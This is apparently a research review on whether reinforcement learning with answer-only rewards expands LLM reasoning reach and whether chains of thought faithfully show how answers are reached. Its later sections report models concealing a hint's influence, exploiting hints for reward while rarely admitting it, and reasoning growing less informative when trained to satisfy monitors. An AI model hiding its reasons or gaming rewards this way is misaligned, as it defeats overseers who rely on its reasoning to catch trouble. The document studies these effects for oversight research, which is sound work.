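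Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts, and training raises the success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to 0 on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%. The trained model is much better for someone who reads a single response, but worse for someone who can generate 256 responses and keep any that passes a reliable checker, because it never solves the second problem.

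### The case against new abilities

The best-known argument that reinforcement learning improves only reliability comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. It runs as follows:

1. A problem is within a model's reach if the model solves it at least once in a large number of attempts.
2. Trained models beat their base models at $k = 1$, but the base models catch up as $k$ grows and then overtake them. According to Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, this pattern held across algorithms, model families and subjects.
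3. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models wrote. Two kinds of analysis support this. One compares which problems each model can solve, and the other measures perplexity, or how surprising a model finds a text.
4. Distillation from a stronger model does extend a model's reach, so the method can detect new abilities when they exist.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' abilities come from the base model and can't go beyond what it can already do. Six popular algorithms gave similar results, and the models trained with them solved far fewer problems in one attempt than the base model could solve in many. As training went on, the range of problems the trained models could solve given many attempts often narrowed.

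The crossing is easy to reproduce. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 7,500 MATH problems and compared it with its base model:

| Attempts | MATH-500, base | MATH-500, GRPO | AIME 2025, base | AIME 2025, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 7.4% | 10.8% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% | 16.0% | 19.1% |
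| 16 | 90.8% | 88.3% | 26.4% | 26.3% |
| 64 | 94.0% | 91.0% | 36.9% | 36.2% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 53.3% | 46.7% |

The final AIME gap is only two problems out of 30, but the MATH-500 gap is 16 out of 500. Programming shows the same pattern. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on basic Python tasks in three separate runs. On average, pass@1 rose from 42.3% to 56.7%, while pass@256 fell from 91.5% to 85.6%.

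Low perplexity is limited evidence that the base model "already had" a solution, because perplexity averages over tokens. If the model gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 99%, perplexity is very low, but the model would write that exact solution only about once in 23,000 attempts. A language model also gives every possible text a probability above zero, so strictly speaking, no solution is outside the base model's distribution. Whether the model already had a solution therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed.

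### Lucky answers

One correct answer in many attempts, which this argument counts as a sign of ability, can also come from guessing. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one, and 256 guesses have a 23% chance. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0% on AIME 2025 at pass@1 and 20% at pass@256, about what random guessing would achieve. The same model reached 53% on AIME 2024, so guessing doesn't explain all of its success.

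Luck probably helps a base model more than a trained one, because the base model's answers vary more. In 2025, Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter version of pass@k that counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. Cai and colleagues cite this work as support for the more optimistic view that training encourages correct reasoning. But the stricter metric requires judging the reasoning, and with hundreds of attempts per problem, even a judge model that rarely accepts a flawed solution has many chances to do so.

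Zhang and colleagues avoided this difficulty with their synthetic word problems, where a program can check every step. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, the range they had used in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, no matter how hard the practice problems were. So lucky answers alone don't explain why pass@1 can rise without pass@128. However, the base model's pass@128 on these problems was already close to 100%, which left almost no room for improvement.

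### Problems gained and problems lost

A falling average can hide gains if losses outnumber them, so Chen and colleagues tracked individual problems. They sampled 256 responses to each of 976 problems from AIME 2025 and two other tests, both before training and at several points during it. The base model never solved 265 of them. By the end of training, the model could solve 38 of those 265, but it failed on 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved.

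Some of these changes are noise. A model that solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts will sometimes fail 256 times in a row. If its chance of success hasn't changed and it solves the problem $c$ times across both batches of 256 attempts, the probability that all the successes fall in the later batch is

$$\frac{\binom{256}{c}}{\binom{512}{c}}$$

This probability is 50% for one correct response and about 3% for five. Only 3 of the 38 gained problems had five or more correct responses, compared with 32 of the 152 lost ones. If training had changed nothing, gains and losses would be about equally common, so the net loss is real, but the evidence for gains is much weaker.

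Chen and colleagues also report that 134 of the 265 problems became solvable at one or more of six checkpoints. That figure may overstate the gains, because repeated testing makes a lucky success more likely. If a model's success rate on a problem stays at 0.1%, it has a 77% chance of failing all of the first 256 attempts, and then a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in the next six batches of 256. The 68 problems that stayed solvable at two or more checkpoints in a row are better evidence of real gains, although some of those could also be luck.

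Gains came early and then shrank. After two passes through the training problems, the model could solve 70 of the 265, compared with 38 after all twenty. Over the last three quarters of the run, from the fifth pass to the twentieth, the model became barely more reliable on the two larger tests (average pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7%) and solved fewer problems when given 256 attempts (pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%).

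Kim and colleagues found a more even balance between gains and losses in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. Averaged over five tests, the model gained 5.4% of problems and lost 6.3% after GRPO training. Three of the tests were 30-question AIME exams, where a single problem shifts the five-test average by 0.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Why rare solutions disappear

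In theory, reinforcement learning should not lose any of these problems. If a base model solves a problem with probability $w$, exact training with a KL penalty would change that probability to

$$\frac{w e^{b}}{w e^{b} + 1 - w}$$

where $b$ grows as the penalty weakens. With $e^b = 1{,}000$, a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time rises to 91%, and one that it never solves stays at zero. Ideal training would thus improve reliability on every problem within reach and add no new ones, much as Yue and colleagues conclude. But the formula treats each problem separately. A real network uses the same weights for all of them, so practice on one problem can help or harm another.

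Zhou attributes the losses to small groups of rollouts. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 8 contains no correct rollout 92% of the time, and such a group gives GRPO no training signal. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep narrowing the range of solutions the model produces, so the model can lose the rare correct solution before sampling it. The losses should therefore occur mainly on "boundary" problems, which the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts.

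Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. Average pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, and pass@256 fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.3%. On the boundary problems in a separate 3,000-problem study, pass@256 fell by 39 points. That drop fits the explanation, but its size is doubtful because one table in the paper lists an average of 654 lost boundary problems, while another lists only 201 lost problems of all kinds.

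Chen and colleagues add that most practice can't extend a model's reach at all. The benefit to pass@k of a small increase in $p$ is proportional to

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For $k = 256$, this is 256 when $p$ is zero but less than a trillionth when $p$ is 1/8. So once a problem has produced one correct rollout in a group of eight, further practice on it probably raises only pass@1. Such practice dominated late in their run. The share of problems the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16% to 64%.

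Rewarding right answers narrows a model's choices more than penalizing wrong ones does. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AGPO*, draw on an earlier analysis by Zhu and colleagues to explain why. Suppose a model has four approaches to a problem:

| Approach | Before | After rewarding A | After penalizing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| B, right | 5% | 3.3% | 7.5% |
| C, wrong | 50% | 33.3% | 25% |
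| D, wrong | 5% | 3.3% | 7.5% |

Both updates raise A to 60%. But rewarding A takes probability from every other approach, including the correct B, while penalizing C spreads the probability it loses across the others in proportion to what they already had. The drawback is that D, which is wrong, also gains. Xu and colleagues note that training on penalties alone can be slow and unstable, and that it needs a base model whose remaining choices are already good.

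Several teams have used these ideas to limit the losses. Chen and colleagues skip problems that the model solves in at least half of its rollouts and give most weight to those it never solves. GRPO gets no signal from a group of rollouts that all fail, so they penalize wrong answers by a fixed amount instead. On OlympiadBench, pass@1 rose from 28.5% to 37.1%, while pass@256 stayed at the base model's 78.5%.

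Zhou treats the hardest problems in nearly the opposite way. If the base model fails a problem in all 8 test attempts, the method excludes that problem from GRPO and only penalizes drift from the base model's responses. On Omni-MATH, this raised pass@1 to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%, both higher than with GRPO. Both remedies may work because they keep the model's behavior on hard problems from drifting while easy problems drive the updates.

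A simpler option is to stop training sooner. In one of Zhou's comparisons, pass@1 was 25.0% after both 300 and 1,000 updates, but pass@256 was 70.2% after 300 and 68.4% after 1,000. Kim and colleagues changed the optimizer to favor weights that still produce high rewards after small changes. Their model lost the ability to solve 2.8% of problems and gained the ability to solve 6.3%.

Much of the narrowing is therefore avoidable, but avoiding it does not show that training extends the range of problems the model can solve. Chen and colleagues' method clearly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on only one of four tests, AIME 2025, where the 10-point gain was three problems in a single run.

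### Longer runs and better problems

At a much larger scale, the range of problems a model can solve seems to grow at first. Tang and colleagues measured pass@1024 during the early training of their trillion-parameter Ring model. It rose, then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They call the two phases "discovery" and "sharpening", and say the first unlocks abilities that were dormant after pretraining.

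The rise is evidence that the model can solve more problems, but it has more than one possible cause. The response window also grew during the first stage, so some problems may have become solvable simply because the model had room to finish. Tang and colleagues describe pretrained knowledge as a "rigid upper bound" and say that reinforcement learning can't invent a proof technique missing from the pretraining data. They did not test this claim directly, but it is compatible with their result, since a model can solve more problems without acquiring new knowledge.

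Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that the runs they studied were too short. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, trained a small model for much longer on a wide mix of tasks, with a KL penalty to limit drift from a reference model that was regularly replaced, and reported that the model's reach expanded. Longer training alone can't explain this, because the run by Chen and colleagues lost reach as it went on. That run repeated the same 7,500 problems twenty times without a KL penalty, so *ProRL*'s more varied problems and its limits on drift may matter as much as its length.

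Cai and colleagues blame the choice of problems. Their method repeats three steps for three rounds:

1. It samples up to 256 responses to each training problem to find those at the edge of the model's reach or just beyond it.
2. A stronger model writes solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the model trains on them.
3. GRPO then trains the model on a range of problems chosen to include the hardest ones while keeping enough that the model can sometimes solve.

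Across five models and three mathematics tests, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The base models had failed on 538 problems in total, counting each model separately. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

These gains don't come from reinforcement learning alone. The model also learned from the teacher's solutions, which is a small amount of distillation, and Yue and colleagues agree that distillation can expand what a model is able to solve. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained only on those solutions, so it can't separate the effect of distillation from that of reinforcement learning.

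Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 0% on AIME 2024 at pass@1 and 16.7% at pass@256, although a much smaller R1 distillation scored 30% in Wu and colleagues' tests. The evaluation probably cut off long responses or failed to extract their answers. If so, part of the apparent increase in the range of problems the model can solve may come from learning to finish before the cutoff.

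The average for ordinary reinforcement learning combines very different results from different models. The training raised pass@256 for Qwen3-8B on all three tests, by 5 to 24 points, and lowered it for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all three, by 10 to 18 points. A result from one model family is therefore a poor basis for a general claim in either direction.

### Tasks missing from pretraining

Zhang and colleagues built their own pretraining data, so they could test the model on problems they knew were missing from it. The base model solved almost none of the problems with 15 to 20 operations, even in 128 attempts, but reinforcement learning on somewhat shorter problems raised its pass@128 on the longer ones. Guessing can't explain the gain because the solutions were checked step by step, and the model couldn't have memorized solutions of a length it had never seen.

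This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can teach composition. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning can teach missing knowledge, since the models failed to transfer their skills to a story setting that pretraining had left out. The models were also tiny, and every problem used the same few arithmetic operations, whereas real mathematics often requires choosing a method as well as carrying out more steps.

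Zhang and colleagues use these results to explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. Studies that found no expansion mostly tested ordinary mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while those that found large gains used synthetic tasks that it barely covers. In their account, reinforcement learning expands this range only if pretraining left room for improvement and the practice problems are just beyond what the model can do reliably.

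That could also explain the small gains on hard tests in the run by Chen and colleagues. The model had room to improve on the tests, which included olympiad problems. But its practice problems came from MATH, and it could already solve most of them in some of its rollouts, so it got little practice at the right level. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by controlling the pretraining data of a large model.

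### Gains from almost no information

Other experiments measure how much a model's score improves when its training data contains too little information to teach it much new mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math repeatedly on a single problem. Its MATH-500 score rose about as much as it did after training on more than a thousand problems. One problem can't contain the methods needed for hundreds of others, so the model must have learned most of them before this training.

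*Spurious Rewards* (2025) tested rewards assigned at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still achieved much of the improvement it had with correct rewards, and rewarding wrong answers also helped. Llama and OLMo models, however, gained little or nothing from random rewards.

A random reward is unrelated to the response, so the updates it produces average to zero in the plain policy gradient. Clipping can change this by favoring tokens that are already probable. *Spurious Rewards* suggests that this strengthened Qwen2.5-Math's existing habit of reasoning in the form of computer code, which worked well for that model. Models without an equally useful habit would not benefit in this way.

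Part of the gain may only be better presentation. Chen and colleagues counted a response as correct if any boxed expression in it matched the reference answer. This raised the base model's scores on every test, so some responses previously marked wrong had contained the right answer in the wrong place. They think the gains from very short training come partly from the model learning to present answers in the form the grader accepts. The gain that Plesner and colleagues saw with uninformative test results supports the same interpretation.

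The test setup matters for Qwen2.5-7B, as it did for Qwen3-14B-Base. Zhou measured a MATH-500 pass@1 of 34.5%, while Cai and colleagues measured 17.7%. Their pass@256 results were much closer, at 96.2% and 94.1%, probably because 256 attempts give the model many chances to produce an answer in the right form.

Better sampling can bring out existing ability with no training at all. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), by Karan and Du, draws responses from a sharpened version of the base model's own distribution:

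$$P(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

This sampling method favors responses that are probable as a whole, rather than picking the most probable token at each step. With it, Qwen2.5-Math scored nearly as well on MATH-500 as it did after GRPO, and better than after GRPO on a programming test. The method takes much more computation per answer, so training may still be a more efficient way to get the same reliability.

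For Qwen models, another possible explanation is that they had memorized the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the beginning of each MATH-500 question. The model often completed the question word for word and answered it correctly, which a comparable Llama model rarely did. The Qwen model could not do this with questions published after Qwen2.5's release. When it was trained on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized, correct rewards consistently improved its performance, but random rewards did not.

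Memorization also weakens the case against new abilities, because pass@k counts a remembered answer as a solved problem and so overstates a base model's ability on old tests. But the case still has support from AIME 2025, which took place after Qwen2.5's release. On that exam, the GRPO model trained by Chen and colleagues solved no more problems than its base model did when each had 256 attempts at each problem.

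## Whether the written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

Grading only the final answer favors good reasoning only to the extent that it leads to more correct answers. If the model can get the answer right without good reasoning, the written reasoning can contain almost anything.

Reasoning that shows how a model reached its answer needs at least three properties:

- **Readable:** a person can follow it.
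- **Sufficient:** a reader can work out the same answer from the text alone.
- **Causally used:** the model would answer differently if the text were missing or changed.

In the cafeteria problem, "subtract the apples used, then add the apples bought" is readable but not sufficient, because it contains no numbers. "23 − 20 = 3, then add 6" is sufficient, but a large model might answer 9 without it, in which case the text isn't causally used. The same sums written in a mix of two languages could be hard to read even if the model needs them to reach the answer.

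### Language and voice

DeepSeek added its language-consistency reward to keep R1 from mixing English and Chinese. The formula is a simple fraction:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

A chain with 900 of its 1,000 words in the target language gets a language reward of 0.9. Because GRPO compares rollouts within a group, losing that 0.1 can matter as much as losing the full point for a right answer. If all 16 rollouts are correct and 15 of them get 1.0 for language, the one with 0.9 gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as a lone wrong answer would. The language reward can therefore strongly affect training on problems the model always solves, where accuracy provides no signal.

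DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, language consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores fell slightly. The effect on R1's own scores could be different. The reward only counts words, so it doesn't measure whether an argument written in one language is clear or confusing.

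The cold start also changed the wording of the reasoning. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1, which learned from rewritten examples, more often writes "I". *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the vivid style mainly to DeepSeek's own design choices and cautions against reading it as human-like intelligence. For some requests that needed no reasoning, DeepSeek had V3 make up a plausible chain of thought to put before the answer. A remark such as "Hmm, let me think" in R1's output may therefore reflect the style of its training examples more than how it solved the problem.

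Tang and colleagues compared the readability of Ring's reasoning with that of GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen3.5-397B on the 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. A language model judged pairs of chains of thought for the same problem, picking the one with clearer writing, better logic and fewer flaws. Ring won most of the comparisons against each of the other models. Tang and colleagues conclude that people find its reasoning easier to follow, but the judging model may have favored Ring's numbered steps and headings, or its much shorter responses, whether or not they help a human reader.

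### Measuring sufficiency and causal use

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured the other two properties before and after reinforcement learning. They used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, which had not been trained to reason at length, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for comparison. They trained with GRPO, using a reward that depended only on the answer, on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically graded puzzles and exercises. Each task had 20,000 examples, and the reasoning could be up to 1,024 tokens long.

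Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the chain of thought off after each token and forces the model to answer. If $p_k$ is the probability of the model's original answer after $k$ tokens of reasoning, and $p_T$ is its probability after all $T$ tokens, then

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here between two yes-or-no distributions with these probabilities. Suppose the answer's probability jumps from 5% to 95% at some point in the chain. With natural logarithms, the score depends on when this happens:

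| When the answer becomes likely | CIR |
|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 0 |
| After the first tenth of the chain | 0.05 |
| After four fifths of the chain | 0.40 |

The second row shows a weakness of the measure. A model that needs its first few steps and then checks the result at length scores almost the same as one that never needed to reason.

The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), uses another model, GPT-4o mini, as a reader. The software deletes the answer from the chain of thought, then asks the reader for an answer twice, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. A chain that said only "Subtract the apples used" would fail because the reader needs the question to find the numbers. A chain can pass without including every necessary step, so a low score is more informative than a high one. Replacing the reader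 with GPT-4.1 mini gave nearly the same results.

For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting the reasoning short hardly changed the answer on those tasks. Tasks with higher scores before training tended to have higher scores afterwards. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

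To test whether the model needed to reason, Yu and colleagues trained another copy to answer directly. The direct copy scored about 5 points higher on average on tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, but the reasoning copy scored 18 points higher on tasks where at least one of them was high. So the low scores mostly reflect tasks the model can learn without writing anything down, such as operations on small matrices. In an extreme case, the Llama model's entire reasoning on one puzzle became "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt.

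On the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, by contrast, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The 7-billion-parameter model also generally improved its SR on the Reasoning Gym tasks. Training on answers alone can therefore produce informative reasoning when the problems require it. However, these were small models with short reasoning, so the share of tasks that declined is weak evidence of what to expect from R1 or Ring.

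### Two ways to raise the scores

The first remedy was a cold start. Yu and colleagues picked eight tasks with CIR and SR close to zero and had OpenAI's o3-mini write explanations for them, as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned the model on the explanations without the final answers, then ran the usual reinforcement learning. The table gives approximate scores at the end of training.

| Explanations used | CIR | SR |
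|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy leveled off at around 30% without explanations and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of explanations. The model given no explanations may have relied on shortcuts because it rarely produced a workable method that reinforcement learning could reward.

The second remedy adds one of the measures to the reward and needs no expert explanations:

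$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

To save computation, CIR used ten cutoff points instead of one after every token. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set to 1, both measures rose, even though each run rewarded only one of them. Final accuracy in these runs was about the same as with the ordinary reward. Accuracy also did not drop in three more runs with the CIR reward. The SR reward was too expensive to repeat because it calls an outside model for every rollout.

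A model could exploit the SR reward by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues recalculated SR after removing paraphrases of the question. Much of the improvement remained. A model could also raise CIR by putting off the decisive step. In a separate check, the reasoning contained more concrete steps and calculations after training with either reward, which is some evidence that the model didn't just learn to delay. The wording of the reasoning was less varied than after the cold start.

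### Planting errors in the reasoning

Another way to test whether a model relies on its written reasoning is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions by Google's Gemma 2 9B, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue.

| Test | Accuracy without inserted errors | Inserted errors that led to a wrong answer |
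|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, difficult reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The GSM8K errors were wrong numbers or operations, while the others were false statements, so the comparison varies both the task and the type of error. When Jia and Mu put false statements into GSM8K solutions, only 6.5% led to a wrong answer. Numerical errors in harder arithmetic problems did so 64.5% of the time. Task difficulty therefore matters much more than error type.

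The researchers conclude that on easy tasks the model mostly ignores its own reasoning. But a model that notices an error in its reasoning and corrects it would also reach the right answer. A judge model sorted the recoveries into silent ones and explicit corrections, and the silent share ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how the researchers worded the judge's instructions. Two human annotators classed many of the supposed corrections as silent. Even in a silent recovery, the model could have reread the question and replaced the bad step, so this test can't fully distinguish ignoring the reasoning from repairing it.

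Errors spread less in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Jia and Mu credit reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek trained that model on R1's outputs with supervised learning, so the model could have learned to check its work by imitating R1.

Reading the text isn't a reliable way to find the steps that mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that twice wrote, while working on a geometry problem, that it might have made a mistake. The first time, its chance of reaching its eventual answer didn't change. The second time, it found a sign error in the position of a point, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. The researchers estimated these chances by having the model continue 50 times from each step. Judge models given only the text picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell well short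 of the best score possible given the noise in the estimates. A judge trained for this task came close to that limit on wrong answers but not on right ones.

Du and colleagues also found that when Qwen3-1.7B used its long-reasoning mode, the share of responses likely to succeed from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. Every continuation included the rest of the reasoning, so this doesn't establish their interpretation that problems are effectively solved before the response begins. A model that reliably works through a calculation would have a high chance of success from the start and still need every step. CIR avoids this problem by forcing the model to answer immediately.

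### Hints that change the answer

Written reasoning can be readable, contain enough to reach the answer, and affect the answer, but still leave out something else that influenced it. Researchers test for this by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, keeping the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and checking whether its reasoning mentions the hint's influence.

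In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added a line to questions saying that a Stanford professor favored a particular option. When R1 switched its answer because of this line, it described the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for V3. Reasoning models from Qwen and Google did so in 47% and 68% of cases, and the best non-reasoning model did so in 13%. But when a black square marked the right option in the example questions and then a possibly wrong one in the test question, R1 mentioned the pattern only 25% of the time. When a user asked "Are you sure?", almost no model gave that as its reason for changing its answer.

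R1 and V3 share a base model, so the comparison is a reasonable before-and-after test of R1's whole pipeline. It can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because R1 was also trained on long supervised examples and V3 had its own instruction and preference training.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a model switched its answer after a hint was added, its reasoning acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that the models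 suppress the information, though final answers are usually short summaries that leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

The cleanest evidence on reinforcement learning comes from testing one model repeatedly during training. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, did this with Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Both could already reason at length, and the reward covered only correctness and format. Another model read the reasoning and judged whether a hint had affected the answer. The score is

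$$\text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

where TPR is the share of affected answers that the reader catches and TNR is the share of unaffected answers that it correctly clears. A reader that catches 70% and clears 80% scores 0.56, while one that suspects every answer scores zero. The table shows the change in this score, averaged over both models.

| Training problems | Gain in the first 300 updates | Further gain by update 800 |
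|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The first column uses the best checkpoint from the early period, so it probably overstates the gains somewhat. Still, training on answers alone made the reasoning more informative at first, and then the improvement slowed or stopped. Scores on the ordinary tests and the hint tests often moved in different directions, so the early improvement wasn't a side effect of better problem solving.

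Longer reasoning didn't help either. When Xiong and colleagues raised the response window for mathematics training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the hint score fell from 0.36 to 0.29, although the model solved slightly more problems. Training on hard problems gave a score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for training on easy ones.

Higher hint scores came with more attention to the prompt, and often with less attention from the answer to the reasoning. The model may therefore mention a hint more often without relying more on what it writes. The results of a second test suggest otherwise for Qwen3-4B. The researchers gave the model ready-made reasoning, some of it written by the larger Qwen3-32B, changed the conclusion and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. Checkpoints with higher hint scores generally followed the changed conclusion more often. The distilled model's results were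 less consistent.

Models are least likely to mention a hint in their reasoning when they are rewarded for using it. Young cites a 2025 experiment in which reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, and they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) found that a classifier reading the network's internal state could predict the use of a hint before the model had written any reasoning. The classifier did this as well as a language model that read the full chain of thought.

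### Should training grade the reasoning?

The argument for grading the written reasoning is that rewarding only the answer reinforces bad reasoning whenever the answer is correct. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) notes that developers rarely reward the reasoning itself, mainly for practical reasons, and that models may learn poor strategies as a result. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that search agents rewarded only for their answers often reasoned unfaithfully even when those answers were correct. Its method rewards reasoning that agrees with the documents the agent retrieved.

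Two other methods, both called FaithRL, grade individual steps. *FaithRL* (2026) gives credit only to faithful steps in successful attempts and concentrates penalties on unfaithful ones. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) cuts the reasoning off when it detects an unsupported sentence and has the model continue from the sound part. "Faithful" in this work mostly means supported by the evidence, so a step can count as faithful even if it had nothing to do with how the model chose its answer.

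The argument against grading the reasoning is that a model can learn to write what the grader likes. Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to act as a reward model and score pairs of responses that had both followed a hint. For every model and hint they tested, it strongly preferred the responses that hid the hint's influence. A chain of thought that defers to a professor looks weaker than a confident, invented justification. GPT-4o was a stand-in for the reward models that companies use, but training against such scores would plausibly teach a model to conceal its reasons. Xiong and colleagues also cite several 2025 studies in which rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor made its reasoning less informative.

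Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer matters for oversight, because people and software can read that reasoning for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, calls this opportunity for oversight "fragile".

Whether grading does harm depends on what the reward measures:

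| Reward | What raises it | What a model could learn instead |
|---|---|---|
| Language consistency | Words in one language | Fluent text with little content |
| SR | Text that is enough to find the answer | Copying the question |
| CIR | Reasoning that changes the answer | Delaying the decisive step |
| A judge's approval | Text that looks sound | Leaving out whatever the judge dislikes |

The first three can produce useless text, but they don't penalize a model for revealing an embarrassing reason. A reward based on a judge's approval can, so it is the riskiest choice if the reasoning will be used for oversight. When training R1, DeepSeek scored helpfulness on the final summary alone, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but scored safety on the reasoning as well. The safety reward may have discouraged either harmful reasoning itself or only its open expression.

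The best-supported option at present is to leave judgments of the reasoning's content out of the reward, and to use a cold start or a measure such as SR where the reasoning would otherwise become vague. Yu and colleagues show that this can work without lowering accuracy, though they didn't measure whether a model would mention a hint. Tests of any such method should also use different readers from the ones that gave the rewards, since a model may have learned to satisfy one judge. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) does this in its experiments on training models for informative reasoning. A 122-billion-parameter Qwen model judges the reasoning during reinforcement learning, and three other models read it in the tests.
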